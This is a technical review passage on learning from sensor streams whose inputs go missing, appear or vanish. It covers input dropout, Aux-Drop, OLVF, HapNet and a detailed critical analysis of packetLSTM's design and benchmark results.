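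An adversary who can remove different inputs from each example is also more powerful than a broken or jammed sensor, which is missing from every example. Globerson and Roweis considered this milder case and found no efficient alternative to trying every combination. That is impractical for spam with hundreds of words, but realistic for a machine with few sensors. If an attacker can silence up to two of 11 sensors for a whole window, there are 67 cases, counting the one with no loss. Engineers can run a recurrent network on all 67 and find the worst result exactly. They can't do this if the attacker can delete individual readings, because a 20-step window from 11 sensors has 220 readings, and there are more than $10^{16}$ ways to choose ten of them.

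Recent work on certified robustness combines random deletion with a majority vote to provide guarantees. The classifier labels many copies of a sequence, each with random elements deleted, and if the majority is large enough, no set of changes up to a certain size can alter the result. *AdaptDel* (2025) adapts the deletion rate to the length of the sequence, which increased the average size of the changes covered, by more than 50%. Its guarantees cover edits to a sequence, so they don't apply directly to a sensor that is missing for the whole sequence.

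A similar count would work for sensors, though. Eleven sensors form 165 different groups of three, and each sensor belongs to 45 of them. If a network uses each group to vote for one of two classes and at least 128 votes agree, no single sensor can change the outcome, even by sending false values. But each vote uses only three sensors, which may be too few for an accurate answer.

### The price on complete inputs

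The main objection to input dropout is that it makes a network less accurate when no inputs are missing. Mena and colleagues' own results are the clearest evidence. The table gives performance with all sensors present, as F1 for crops and $R^2$ for the other two tasks. The ensemble averages the predictions of separate models, one trained on each sensor.

| Task | Ordinary training | ISensD | Ensemble |
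|---|---|---|---|
| Crop type | 0.648 | 0.598 | 0.605 |
| Vegetation moisture | 0.714 | 0.655 | 0.313 |
| Air pollution | 0.917 | 0.525 | 0.308 |

For air pollution, the share of variation that the model failed to explain rose from 8% to 48%, an increase few users would accept in exchange for protection against missing inputs. The ensemble was generally the most robust when sensors went missing, but the robustness score compares each model with its own performance on complete data, so a model that ignored its inputs would get a perfect score.

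Mena and colleagues suspect that their network concentrated on incomplete examples because complete ones were rare. With three sensors, only one of the seven possible combinations includes all three. The two-detector example suggests another cause. Its weights add up to ⅔, so the estimate is a third too small when both detectors work, whereas ordinary training would have produced no error. The later benchmark *Reliable Virtual Sensing* also found that both ISensD and Brandt and colleagues' pretraining worsened results on complete data.

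Supporters reply that supplying the mask, as the surgical sensor does, lets a network treat complete and incomplete inputs differently. ISensD, however, gives its network no mask. In the two-detector example, a network with the mask could use weights of ½ and ½ when both detectors work and a weight of 1 on the working detector when the other fails. Training on complete data first also seems to help, since Bohez and colleagues' robot lost almost no performance.

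How much accuracy a network loses when inputs are missing also depends on how redundant the sensors are. Zhou and colleagues measured this by letting their controller reduce the amount of sensing. For recognising activities, accuracy was 99.10% with full sensing and 99.12% with 38% of it. For detecting stress, it was 91.4% both with full sensing and with 43%. But for classifying stages of sleep, it fell from 79.9% to 78.2% with 73% of the sensing, and to 67.4% with 54%. The controller chose which sensors to keep, so random losses would probably reduce accuracy more.

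Complete inputs may also be too rare to deserve priority. If each of 20 detectors works 95% of the time and they fail independently, all 20 work at once only 36% of the time. Far more than 5% of the detectors on California's freeways have been out of action, so a network that performs best only with complete data would seldom do so there.

Input dropout can remove only the inputs that engineers have listed, so it does not help with detector D, which nobody had announced. *Aux-Drop* adapts dropout to unannounced inputs.

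## The case for learners that accept a changing list of inputs

Imputation, masks and input dropout all need a list of possible inputs, and detector D isn't on it. Some researchers therefore want the model to keep learning while it runs, adding weights when an input appears and leaving that input's weights unused when it stops arriving.

Researchers met the problem early in text classification, because every new word is a new input. In their review, Agarwal and colleagues trace the field to a 2005 method by Katakis and colleagues that let a simple probabilistic classifier accept new inputs. The list of inputs can get very long. The reviewers extracted 152,257 inputs from 6,047 emails in a spam collection and kept only the 7,500 most frequent for their tests.

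### From growing lists to arbitrary change

Early algorithms assumed that the list of inputs changes in an orderly way. In 2016, Zhang and colleagues studied data streams that gain inputs but never lose them. Researchers call them trapezoidal because a table of the data gets wider as it gets longer. The assumption would hold for a road where crews keep adding detectors and none wears out.

*Learning with Feature Evolvable Streams* (Hou, Zhang and Zhou, 2017) assumes that new inputs replace all the old ones after a short overlap. Its example is a nature reserve with battery-powered sensors. The staff know roughly when the batteries will run out, so they put out new sensors shortly before, and both sets send data for a while.

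During the overlap, the method learns to calculate the old readings from the new ones. It looks for the table of weights $M$ with the smallest squared error over the overlapping rounds:

$$\min_M \sum_t \lVert x^{\text{old}}_t - M^\top x^{\text{new}}_t \rVert^2, \qquad M^{*} = \Big(\sum_t x^{\text{new}}_t x^{\text{new}\top}_t\Big)^{-1} \Big(\sum_t x^{\text{new}}_t x^{\text{old}\top}_t\Big)$$

Suppose there is one sensor of each kind, and the old one reads 10, 12 and 8 while the new one reads 5, 6 and 4. Then $M$ is 2. If the new sensor later reads 7, the method passes 14 to the old model, which can carry on working.

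The inverse in this formula exists only if the overlap has at least as many rounds as there are new inputs. In nearly all of the 30 data sets that Hou and colleagues used, the overlap had fewer rounds than there were new inputs, so many different maps would have fitted it equally well.

Once the old sensors are dead, two linear models run side by side. One receives the reconstructed readings and keeps everything it learned before the change. The other receives the new readings and starts from scratch. The final prediction is a weighted average of the two. Both weights start at ½, and after each round the method updates them by

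$$\alpha_{i,t+1} = \frac{\alpha_{i,t}\, e^{-\eta \ell_{i,t}}}{\sum_j \alpha_{j,t}\, e^{-\eta \ell_{j,t}}}, \qquad \eta = \sqrt{\frac{8 \ln 2}{T}}$$

where $\ell_{i,t}$ is the loss of model $i$ in round $t$ and $T$ is the number of rounds after the change. For 1,000 rounds, $\eta$ is 0.074. If the old model loses 0.2 per round and the new one 0.6, the old model's weight rises to 0.82 after 50 rounds and 0.95 after 100.

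Regret is the gap between a learner's total loss and that of the best choice in hindsight. Hou and colleagues proved that the total loss $L$ of the weighted average satisfies

$$L \le \min(L_{\text{old}}, L_{\text{new}}) + \sqrt{\frac{T}{2} \ln 2}$$

For 1,000 rounds the last term is 18.6, or less than 0.02 per round, and this per-round amount shrinks as $T$ grows. The learner therefore does almost as well as the better model, even when nobody knows in advance which model is better. But if both models are poor, the average can also be poor and still satisfy the bound. The proof also requires losses between 0 and 1, whereas the logistic loss in the classification experiments can exceed 1. Setting $\eta$ requires knowing $T$ in advance.

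A second version picks one of the two models at random, according to their weights, and keeps adding to the weaker model's weight so that it can recover quickly. Its bound compares it with a harder standard, a learner that starts with the old model and switches to the new one at the best possible moment. Hou and colleagues call this bound tighter, but its extra term is larger, at 68 for 1,000 rounds, so the guarantee is stronger only if a well-timed switch saves about 50 units of loss.

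In nine small data sets with a simulated change and an overlap of only 5 or 10 rounds, the weighted average always beat starting from scratch. On credit-card approvals, for example, its accuracy was 84.9%, compared with 76.7% for the model that started from scratch. In twenty larger sets of news text, where one language served as the old inputs and another as the new, the two methods never differed by more than 0.3 points, because the new model had time to learn. The map is therefore useful mainly just after a change, which still matters if the aim is good performance at every moment, as *Storage Fit Learning with Feature Evolvable Streams* (2020) describes it.

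In many real changes, there is no period when all the old and new inputs arrive together. In the freeway table, detector B sends its last count at step 3, and detector D sends its first at step 4. *Prediction with Unpredictable Feature Evolution* (2019) relaxes the assumption that such a period exists by letting the old inputs vanish at different times.

*Online Learning from Data Streams with Varying Feature Spaces* (Beyazit, Alagurajah and Wu, 2019) allows inputs to come and go without any pattern. Its algorithm, OLVF, predicts from the inputs that the current example and the classifier have in common. If the classifier has weights for A, B and C, and an example contains B, C and D, it uses B and C. A second classifier uses the set of inputs present to estimate how reliable this partial prediction is, and that estimate scales the weight updates. A final step prunes the model to limit its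 size.

In *Aux-Drop*, Agarwal and colleagues object that OLVF loses information by projecting onto shared inputs. Some other algorithms reconstruct the absent inputs from the present ones, which amounts to imputation over a growing list of inputs.

### Neural networks with room to grow

Aux-Net, an early neural method, gives each intermittent input its own layer. It builds on a network in which every hidden layer makes a prediction, and it combines these predictions by hedging, the kind of weighting that Hou and colleagues use for their two models. The extra layers make it very large. Agarwal and colleagues calculate that with 200 intermittent inputs, it would need about 32 million more weights than Aux-Drop.

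Aux-Drop needs only one unit per intermittent input. Inputs that are always present enter at the first layer, and intermittent inputs enter at a later one, the third in most of the tests, where each has its own unit. When an input is absent, the network switches off its unit and freezes the weights attached to the input. It then switches off other units at random until a fixed share of the layer is off, so the units of absent inputs count toward the dropout that would have happened anyway.

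In a layer of 100 units with a dropout rate of 30%, 30 units are off at any time. If five of twelve intermittent inputs are missing, the network drops their five units first, then picks 25 more at random from the other 95, so each of those has a 26% chance of being dropped. When a new input appears, the network adds a unit and its connections. It treats an obsolete input as missing, so it keeps that input's unit. The layer must also be large enough for the network to drop the units of all the intermittent inputs at once. At a 30% dropout rate, the layer needs more than three units per intermittent input, and one test with 121 such inputs used 400 units.

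The method requires at least one permanent input. Agarwal and colleagues point out that engineers can remove this requirement by letting every input join at the first layer, which made little difference to the errors in their tests.

The experiment closest to detector D's situation used SUSY, a data set of a million simulated particle collisions. Two inputs were always present. Six more appeared one after another without notice, and each vanished after 400,000 examples. Aux-Drop misclassified 26.1% of examples, compared with 28.6% for a network that used only the two permanent inputs. Its advantage grew as the new inputs arrived and faded as they left. In a similar test on HIGGS, another physics data set, the gain was much smaller (43.5% errors compared with 44.1%).

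HapNet replaces hedging with the attention mechanism of transformers. In *Hedging Is Not All You Need*, Buckchash, Biswas and colleagues (2024) trained it on several copies of each example, each with different intermittent inputs masked. They tested it on 1,096 records of Italian electricity demand, where the task was to tell the winter half of the year from the summer half. With half of the intermittent readings available, HapNet's loss was 0.451, compared with 0.603 for Aux-Drop and 0.698 for Aux-Net. Aux-Net did no better than answering "50%" every time, which would give a loss of 0.693.

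On other data the ranking is less clear, and always guessing the more common class does surprisingly well. The table shows the number of errors with roughly a quarter of the values missing. The second column shows how many errors this guessing would produce, calculated from the class ratios in Agarwal and colleagues' review.

| Data set | Always the commoner class | OLVF | Aux-Drop | HapNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
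| svmguide3 (vehicles) | 296 | 346 | 297 | 300 |
| magic04 (particle showers) | 6,687 | 6,152 | 5,537 | 6,392 |
| a8a (incomes) | 7,841 | 8,994 | 6,711 | 6,514 |

None of the three methods beat guessing on svmguide3. On a8a, with inputs accumulating gradually, Aux-Drop made 7,851 errors, ten more than guessing. Agarwal and colleagues take its lead over OLVF on a8a as a sign that Aux-Drop improves with more data, but a model that ignored its inputs would have had about the same lead.

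Buckchash and colleagues also tried a harder problem, in which values arrive in order but nobody knows which sensors are missing, so a value's position no longer identifies its source. They added a recurrent network to HapNet to handle this. The combined model made 513 errors on the 1,096 electricity records, which are almost evenly split between the two classes, so it did little better than chance.

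### Drawing the inputs as a picture

In *Haphazard Inputs as Images in Online Learning*, Agarwal and colleagues use an existing image classifier instead of building a special network. At each step they draw the available inputs as a bar chart of 224 by 224 pixels and give it to ResNet-34, which was already trained on photographs and continues to learn online. Each input keeps a colour chosen at random when it first appears. The height of its bar is its z-score, calculated from the readings so far and cut off at three standard deviations.

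The bars get narrower as more inputs arrive. With four inputs, each bar is 40 pixels wide and the gaps are 12. With 100, the formula gives bars one pixel wide and no gaps, so the researchers would draw a larger chart and shrink it, which could lose detail. D's first reading is also a problem because a standard deviation needs at least two readings.

The table gives balanced accuracy, in percent, with half the inputs available at each step. OVFM is one of the algorithms that reconstruct absent inputs.

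| Data set | OLVF | OVFM | Aux-Net | Aux-Drop | Bar charts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| magic04 | 54.6 | 54.1 | 50.1 | 59.3 | 67.1 |
| a8a | 66.5 | 66.0 | 50.0 | 55.3 | 65.2 |
| SUSY | 53.2 | 62.9 | 57.9 | 68.8 | 69.3 |
| HIGGS | 51.2 | 51.4 | 50.0 | 53.1 | 53.9 |

The bar charts did best on three of the four sets, but only on magic04 by a wide margin. On a8a, OLVF beat Aux-Drop by 11 points, reversing their earlier ranking by number of errors. About 76% of a8a's examples belong to one class, and OLVF apparently made more mistakes overall but recognised the rarer class better. With only a quarter of the inputs available, Aux-Drop scored exactly 50% on a8a, no better than always giving the same answer.

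The mask, which marks each absent input with an X, also helped slightly on magic04, raising the score from 67.1% to 67.8%. Speed depends little on the number of inputs. Processing a million examples took just under six hours for both SUSY, with eight inputs, and HIGGS, with 21, or about a fiftieth of a second per example. That is fast enough for a detector that reports every 30 seconds, though the researchers used a powerful graphics processor.

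Each chart shows only the present step. A line graph could show the past, but Agarwal and colleagues rule it out because online learning does not allow them to store old data. A recurrent network could carry that information in its hidden state instead, as packetLSTM does. That would hardly improve results on these benchmarks. The a8a dataset, for example, consists of separate people's census records, and one person's income is of little use for predicting the next person's.

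### Agents whose sensors change

Bonnici, Gouaïch and Michel (2020), in *Input Addition and Deletion in Reinforcement*, tested the simplest way to change a recurrent network's inputs. They partly trained a small network with three GRU layers, added or removed an input, and then continued training. The network kept its old weights, and the weights for any new input started at zero. For comparison, they trained a second network from scratch on the new list of inputs. They used artificial data, which let them control how useful each of two inputs was and how much the two overlapped.

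Keeping the old weights was better on average than restarting the network, over 1,000 runs of each setting. In one run where a useful second input arrived, the restarted network's error was typically about four times as high. In another, where a useful input disappeared, its error was only about 10% higher, and the network with the old weights didn't solve the task either, because old weights can't replace information that the remaining input lacks. The old weights helped even when the original input had been irrelevant to the task. Bonnici and colleagues suggest that the network had still learned something about the structure of the data, or had perhaps only learned to ignore the useless input.

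Despite the paper's title, this experiment used supervised learning, with the correct outputs supplied. A robot that learns from rewards must work out which of its actions earned them. Bonnici and colleagues left that harder case to later work.

Tang and Ha (2021), in *The Sensory Neuron as a Transformer*, built agents that need no new weights when the number of inputs changes. For tasks with numerical sensors, they apply the same small LSTM separately to every input, along with the agent's previous action. From each input's recent behaviour, the LSTM produces a list of numbers, $k_i$, that helps the agent identify it. Leaving out some learned scaling, the agent then combines the readings $x_i$ as

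$$m_j = \sum_i \tanh\!\left(\frac{q_j \cdot k_i}{\sqrt{d}}\right) x_i$$

where each $q_j$ is a fixed list of $d$ numbers. The order of the inputs doesn't affect a sum, and an absent input simply drops out of it. An ordinary network turns the values $m_j$ into an action.

Tang and Ha tested their agent on a task with five inputs, in which a cart has to swing up a pole and balance it. An ordinary network scored 593, but only 38 when they shuffled its inputs. Their agent scored 472 with the inputs in their usual order and 471 with them shuffled. It scored 461 with five extra inputs of pure noise, although they had to halve the sum by hand to allow for the larger number of inputs.

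The agent needs time to recognise each input. When Tang and Ha reshuffled the inputs every 100 steps, its score fell to 242. The agent also doesn't learn after training, so it can use a new sensor only if the signal resembles one it already knows. The extra inputs in these tests were copies or noise, not new measurements like those from an added radar. Training for the cart alone took about three days on 256 processors. A follow-up, *Optimizing Sensory Neurons* (2025), changes the attention mechanism to speed up training.

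An agent that accepts any number of inputs can still depend heavily on particular ones. *Towards self-organized control* (2021) used a network of identical cells to balance a pole, then deleted single inputs. Losing the cart's position did little harm, but losing a reading of the pole's angular velocity seriously reduced performance.

### When does the true answer arrive?

Tang and Ha's agent needs no feedback once it is in use, but OLVF, Aux-Drop and the bar-chart method learn from the true answer after every prediction. Systems that forecast their own sensors, such as those for traffic or electricity demand, come closest to having that answer each time, because the sensors later measure it. But a system that forecasts an hour ahead must wait an hour for the measurement, and if it makes a new forecast with each detector report, every 30 seconds, it will have made 120 more by then.

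Sensor faults can also affect the values the network learns to predict. If the network forecasts detector A, an outage at A removes both an input and the value needed to correct the network. The fault at detector E is worse, because an online learner learns to predict each false 10.

In other applications the correct answer comes late or has to come from a person. A spam filter gets a correction only if someone reports a mistake. One benchmark in this field involves predicting whether a borrower is a good credit risk, which a real lender may not find out for years. Hou and colleagues' only real data set came from tracking moving goods with radio tags. The researchers recorded the true positions themselves, but a warehouse that already had those positions would not need the predictions.

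*Online Learning in Variable Feature Spaces under Incomplete Supervision* (He, Yuan and colleagues, 2021) addresses streams where the true label arrives only occasionally. Unlabelled examples can be given the labels of similar ones, but examples with different inputs are hard to compare, and an online learner can't store them all. The method therefore places every example in a common space made up of all the inputs seen so far, and keeps only a compact approximation of how the examples are arranged in it.

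Zhuo, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Extension OL-MDISF*, combine this idea with a check for changes in the data and a statistical model that handles both numbers and categories. They tested it on 14 data sets with between 10% and 90% of the labels missing. On credit-card approvals with arbitrarily changing inputs, the error fell from 28.6% with 10% of the labels missing to 15.7% with 90% missing. On a diabetes data set, it rose from 28.4% to 43.0%. Losing labels should not nearly halve a learner's error, so these figures are a poor guide to how missing labels affect accuracy.

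## packetLSTM: one recurrent unit for each input

Aux-Drop, OLVF and the bar-chart classifier all accept a changing list of inputs, but they carry only their learned weights from one step to the next. In 2024, Agarwal and colleagues tried to add a memory with packetLSTM, a network that gives each input its own small LSTM. At each step, the network runs only the units whose inputs have arrived, and it adds a unit whenever a new input appears.

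### Private and shared memories

An LSTM has two memories, the hidden state $h$ and the memory cell $c$, which the packetLSTM paper calls short-term and long-term memory. In packetLSTM, each unit has its own short-term memory, but all units share one long-term memory. When input $j$ arrives at step $t$, its unit receives the reading $x$, the time $\Delta$ since that input last arrived, the short-term memory $h'$ that the unit stored then, and the shared memory $c_{t-1}$ from the previous step.

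The units are Time-LSTM cells, which Zhu and colleagues designed in 2017 to model users' behaviour. Every weight below belongs to one unit alone:

$$i = \sigma(W_i x + U_i h' + v_i \odot c_{t-1} + b_i)$$
$$T_1 = \sigma(W_1 x + \sigma(Q_1 \Delta) + b_1)$$
$$T_2 = \sigma(W_2 x + \sigma(Q_2 \Delta) + b_2)$$
$$\tilde{c} = (1 - i \odot T_1) \odot c_{t-1} + i \odot T_1 \odot \tanh(W_a x + U_a h' + b_a)$$
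$$c^j_t = (1 - i) \odot c_{t-1} + i \odot T_2 \odot \tanh(W_c x + U_c h' + b_c)$$
$$o = \sigma(W_o x + Q_o \Delta + U_o h' + v_o \odot \tilde{c} + b_o)$$
$$h^j_t = o \odot \tanh(\tilde{c})$$

The input gate $i$ sets how much of the shared memory the unit overwrites, so $1 - i$ acts as a forget gate. The two time gates, $T_1$ and $T_2$, depend on the reading and on how long the input was absent. $T_1$ controls how much the new reading affects the unit's current output, and $T_2$ controls how much of it enters the unit's version of the shared memory.

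Each active unit now has its own version of the shared memory, $c^j_t$, and a new short-term memory, $h^j_t$. If $F_t$ is the set of inputs present, the network combines them as

$$c_t = \mathrm{AGG}_{j \in F_t}\, c^j_t, \qquad h_t = \mathrm{AGG}_{j \in F_t}\, h^j_t, \qquad \hat{y}_t = \mathrm{FCN}([\,c_t;\ h_t\,])$$

AGG is the mean, maximum, minimum or sum, taken separately for each of the 64 numbers in a memory. All four work for any number of units. FCN is an ordinary two-layer network that makes the prediction.

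This calculation uses only detectors A, B and D from steps 2 to 4 of the freeway example. Each memory is a single number to keep the arithmetic short. Every unit keeps half of the shared memory and adds half of its new content, and AGG is the maximum. The shared memory starts at 0, and the new content values are invented.

| Step | Units that run | New content | Each unit's version | Shared memory afterwards |
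|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | A, B | A 0.8, B 0.4 | A 0.4, B 0.2 | 0.4 |
| 3 | B | B 0.2 | B 0.3 | 0.3 |
| 4 | A, D | A 0.6, D −0.2 | A 0.45, D 0.05 | 0.45 |

At step 3, A is missing, so its unit stays idle and its private memory doesn't change. The shared memory is now 0.3, of which 0.2 is left over from A's contribution at step 2. At step 4, A's unit resumes from its stored memory with an elapsed time of 2. B has gone for good, but the network can't detect this, so it keeps B's unit. D gets a new unit with a fresh short-term memory, an elapsed time of 0 and the current shared memory. D's weights are still untrained, and when AGG is the maximum, one untrained unit can override all the others if its values are high.

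The units run in parallel, so A's unit can't use D's reading from the same step. The two readings are combined only in the aggregation and the final network, or a step later through the shared memory.

The units also share no weights, so packetLSTM has to train D's unit from scratch, even though D counts vehicles just as A does. Tang and Ha's agent applies one LSTM to all its inputs, which lets it use a new sensor that resembles an old one.

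Agarwal and colleagues also built packetGRU and packetRNN, which use GRUs and simple recurrent units. These have only one kind of memory, and it stays private. In packetRNN, each active unit computes

$$h^j_t = \tanh(W x + U h' + b)$$

and the final network receives the aggregate of these values. Nothing passes from one input's unit to another's.

### Results on five data sets

The researchers trained packetLSTM online and tested it on the four data sets from the bar-chart tests (magic04, a8a, SUSY and HIGGS) and on film reviews (imdb). In the first four, they kept each input with a probability of 0.25, 0.5 or 0.75 at every step. The reviews have natural gaps, because each of 7,500 words is an input and a typical review contains 1.65% of them.

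The table compares packetLSTM's balanced accuracy, in percent, with that of the best of ten earlier methods. The best earlier method varies by row, but it is Aux-Drop in every case for magic04, SUSY and HIGGS.

| Data set | Best earlier, 25% kept | packetLSTM, 25% | Best earlier, 50% | packetLSTM, 50% | Best earlier, 75% | packetLSTM, 75% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| magic04 | 56.0 | 61.3 | 59.3 | 68.3 | 63.2 | 73.6 |
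| a8a | 60.7 | 60.5 | 66.5 | 67.7 | 71.0 | 71.1 |
| SUSY | 62.0 | 62.8 | 68.8 | 69.3 | 73.6 | 73.9 |
| HIGGS | 51.2 | 52.2 | 53.1 | 55.5 | 55.6 | 58.7 |

On imdb, packetLSTM scored 85.1, compared with 82.2 for an ensemble of simple Bayesian classifiers from 2006. It came first in 12 of 13 comparisons, with a lead that ranged from 10 points on magic04 to almost nothing on a8a.

Some of these scores are only slightly better than always guessing the more common class. With a quarter of the inputs, packetLSTM classified 54.2% of the HIGGS records correctly, compared with 53.0% for that guess. On a8a the figures were 77.9% and 75.9%. The HIGGS difference isn't luck, since the sampling error with a million records is about 0.05 points, but a classifier this inaccurate would have few uses. Deleting this many inputs also leaves some records with nothing to predict from. If each of SUSY's eight inputs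 independently has a 25% chance of being kept, about a tenth of the records lose all eight.

One of packetLSTM's scores on HIGGS looks wrong. The model scored 58.7 with 75% of the inputs and 77.1 with 95%, but only 63.3 in a separate test where all 21 inputs were present for the last 200,000 records. Having the last few inputs should not lower the score by about 14 points.

The tuning may also have favoured packetLSTM. This kind of online test has no separate test set, so the researchers chose packetLSTM's learning rate and aggregation by its score on the same streams, with half the inputs kept. They set Aux-Drop's values for SUSY and HIGGS by judgement because a search would have taken too much computing. Better settings for Aux-Drop might reduce packetLSTM's lead of one to three points on HIGGS.

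Another part of packetLSTM's gains comes from converting each reading to a running z-score. Without this rescaling, its score on magic04 with 75% of the inputs fell from 73.6 to 70.5, still well above Aux-Drop's. On imdb, it did slightly better without rescaling.

### Mean, maximum or sum

The choice of aggregation made little difference on most data sets but a large one on the film reviews, where the mean scored 85.1, the sum 83.6, the maximum 77.9 and the minimum 77.6. Agarwal and colleagues recommend the maximum when most inputs are present and the mean when most are missing. On a8a, the maximum scored 73.3 and the mean 66.5 with 95% of the inputs present, but both scored about 50 with 5% present. SUSY is an exception to the rule, as the mean did slightly better at every level of input availability.

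The sum grows and shrinks with the number of units, which is a weakness when the inputs are sensors. If 20 units each contribute 0.3, the total is 6, and it drops to 3 when half the sensors fail, even if nothing has changed on the road. The researchers tested this on a8a by switching between 25% and 75% of the inputs every 100 records. The mean scored 62.8 and the sum 54.2.

### One LSTM, or a transformer

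A simpler option is to fill in missing inputs and feed everything to a single LSTM. Agarwal and colleagues point out that this violates the problem's constraints, because it requires knowing the total number of inputs in advance. They tested it anyway with three kinds of imputation: the input's last value, the mean of its last five values, and a Gaussian copula, which estimates missing inputs from their statistical relationship with the others.

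The researchers also tried transformers, which can take a varying number of items. The Set Transformer treats its inputs as an unordered set, so it receives no information about which sensor produced each value. Their own HapTransformer fixes this by giving each input a learned list of numbers that identifies it. The table shows balanced accuracy with half the inputs kept, except for imdb, where the gaps are natural. A dash means the copula method did not work on that data set.

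| Method | magic04 | a8a | SUSY | HIGGS | imdb |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One LSTM, last value | 59.9 | 59.5 | 64.2 | 52.9 | 50.4 |
| One LSTM, mean of last five | 64.0 | 65.2 | 66.3 | 54.5 | 50.4 |
| One LSTM, Gaussian copula | 64.5 | – | 66.9 | 54.8 | – |
| Set Transformer | 59.5 | 50.0 | 62.0 | 50.3 | 51.1 |
| HapTransformer | 66.6 | 66.0 | 69.1 | 55.2 | 69.4 |
| packetLSTM | 68.3 | 67.7 | 69.3 | 55.5 | 85.1 |

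The single LSTM finished ahead only once, on a8a with 75% of the inputs, where filling gaps with the mean of the last five values gave 71.3 against packetLSTM's 71.1. Repeated runs varied by more than that difference. HapTransformer came within half a point of packetLSTM on SUSY and HIGGS but fell far behind on the film reviews. Knowing which input is which clearly matters, since the Set Transformer did no better than chance on a8a. (The language models BERT and DistilBERT, which received the readings as text, also stayed at about 50% on every data set.)

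### Inputs that leave and return

To test longer absences than random deletion produces, Agarwal and colleagues divided the million HIGGS records into five intervals of 200,000. Half of the inputs were present in the first, third and fifth intervals, and the other half in the second and fourth.

| Interval | Inputs present | Aux-Drop | packetLSTM |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | First half | 53.5 | 58.7 |
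| 2 | Second half | 53.2 | 53.3 |
| 3 | First half | 53.0 | 60.4 |
| 4 | Second half | 51.7 | 53.9 |
| 5 | First half | 50.8 | 60.5 |

Aux-Drop got worse each time the same inputs came back, while packetLSTM got better. The researchers also compared packetLSTM with a copy they retrained in each interval on the available inputs. The original packetLSTM, which kept its earlier learning, was 1.6 points better in the third interval, 0.9 in the fourth and 1.9 in the fifth. On SUSY, the advantage was less than 0.1 points, and Aux-Drop did about as well as packetLSTM.

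packetLSTM more likely retains what it learned about an absent input through its weights than through the private short-term memories that Agarwal and colleagues credit. An idle unit receives no corrections, so its weights should be unchanged when its input returns. A short-term memory that has sat idle for 200,000 records holds a trace of one old particle collision, which doesn't help classify a new one. On HIGGS, about 98% of packetLSTM's weights belong to single inputs, and only the small final network has to serve both halves. Keeping these weights is an advantage for sensors that stop reporting for weeks, and it doesn't depend on the recurrent memory.

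In another test, inputs only arrived. As the share of HIGGS inputs available rose from 20% to 100% in five stages, packetLSTM's score rose from 54.3 to 63.3 and Aux-Drop's from 53.5 to 61.2. In a further test, inputs only vanished, also in stages, and packetLSTM's score fell from 59.9 to 51.3 and Aux-Drop's from 57.6 to 50.9. These scores are averages over 200,000 records, equivalent to 69 days of readings from a detector that reports every 30 seconds, so they don't show how soon a new unit becomes useful.

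### Does the network use time?

Agarwal and colleagues argue that packetLSTM, unlike earlier methods for haphazard inputs, exploits the order in which data arrive. A model can do this only if earlier records contain something relevant to the present one. Freeway records do, because a queue at step 3 is usually still there at step 4.

In the benchmark streams, by contrast, time is just a record's place in the file. According to the data archive OpenML, the HIGGS records come from Monte Carlo simulation, in which a program generates collisions from random draws. *HIGGS* (Whiteson, 2014) lists inputs such as momenta, angles and masses, but no time of measurement. SUSY and magic04 are also Monte Carlo simulations. The reviews in imdb are unconnected to one another, as are the census records in a8a.

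Earlier gaps in the inputs don't help predict later ones either. In their review of the field, Agarwal and colleagues class magic04, a8a, SUSY and HIGGS as synthetic because researchers make them haphazard by deleting each input independently at random.

If the records are independent, then once the network has learned its weights,

$$P(y_t \mid x_t, x_{t-1}, x_{t-2}, \dots) = P(y_t \mid x_t)$$

and the memory it carries from earlier records is noise, which the gates can at best learn to ignore. The shared memory mixes each collision with the ones before it in the file, though they have nothing to do with each other.

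The imputation results fit this. If an input has variance $\sigma^2$ and its successive values are unrelated, replacing a missing value with the last one gives an expected squared error of $2\sigma^2$, while using the mean of the last five gives $1.2\sigma^2$. In a slowly changing sensor series, the last value would often be better. In Agarwal and colleagues' tests, the mean of five gave higher accuracy in all 12 comparisons with deleted inputs, by up to 5.6 points. The order of the data therefore hurt the single LSTM too, because filling a gap with the last value meant copying a reading from a different particle or person.

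They also tested whether modelling elapsed time helps, and concluded that it does. The table shows their scores with 75% of the inputs kept. The decay version uses a plain LSTM cell and shrinks its short-term memory during a gap, as GRU-D does.

| Type of unit | Uses elapsed time | magic04 | a8a | SUSY | HIGGS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain LSTM | No | 69.9 | 70.3 | 73.3 | 57.1 |
| LSTM with decay | Yes | 69.8 | 70.8 | 73.4 | 57.0 |
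| Time-LSTM | Yes | 73.6 | 71.1 | 73.9 | 58.7 |

Elapsed time can't help with inputs that vanish at random from unrelated records, and the decay version did little or no better than the plain one. The Time-LSTM cells did better, but they also have additional gates that depend on the current reading, and "peephole" weights that feed the shared memory into the input gate and $\tilde{c}$ into the output gate. These additions are a more plausible source of the gain than the use of time. On imdb, where the gaps are natural, the Time-LSTM cells scored 85.1 and the plain ones 85.2.

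Another experiment let the final network use the private memories of all the units, including those whose inputs were absent. This changed the benchmark scores by no more than about 0.2 points, so the researchers left absent units out. That choice might be a mistake on real sensor data. On a freeway, for example, including them would be valuable, because the last known state of a detector that has stopped reporting gives some information about the traffic there.

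packetRNN provides a further check, since it has no shared memory. With no modelling of elapsed time in either, it beat packetLSTM on magic04 at all three levels, by 1.6 to 2.3 points, though it did much worse on a8a when 25% or 75% of the inputs were present. packetGRU, which also lacks a shared memory, scored 73.4 on a8a with 75% of the inputs, more than any version of packetLSTM at that level.

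Two models that use only the current record, HapTransformer and the bar-chart classifier from Agarwal and colleagues, also come close to packetLSTM. With 75% of the inputs, the bar-chart classifier scored 74.3 on magic04 and 74.2 on SUSY, ahead of packetLSTM's 73.6 and 73.9. packetLSTM did better on HIGGS (58.7 against 58.1) and a8a (71.1 against 70.6), and its lead on those two was larger when fewer inputs were present.

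So the benchmark gains are evidence that separate units with a common classifier are a good way to learn from a changing set of inputs, not that the recurrent memory works. The memory may well be more useful on a real sensor stream, where the last few minutes do matter, but that needs its own test. Researchers could clear all the memories before each record and see whether the score drops, or run a real time series once in its true order and once shuffled, though the packetLSTM paper does neither.

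### How much the network grows

A unit whose memories each hold $s$ numbers has $4s^2 + 17s$ weights. When $s$ is 64, each input needs 17,472 weights, and the final network adds 8,450. HIGGS, with 21 inputs, needs about 375,000 weights, and imdb needs about 131 million. Giving a unit to each of California's 25,000 sensors would take 437 million weights, which is large but not impractical.

Computing time grows much more slowly, because the software processes all the active units in one multiplication. When the share of available HIGGS inputs doubled from 25% to 50%, the time for a million records rose only from 4,397 to 4,500 seconds. This is under 5 milliseconds per record on ordinary processors, about a fifth of the bar-chart classifier's time on the same data.

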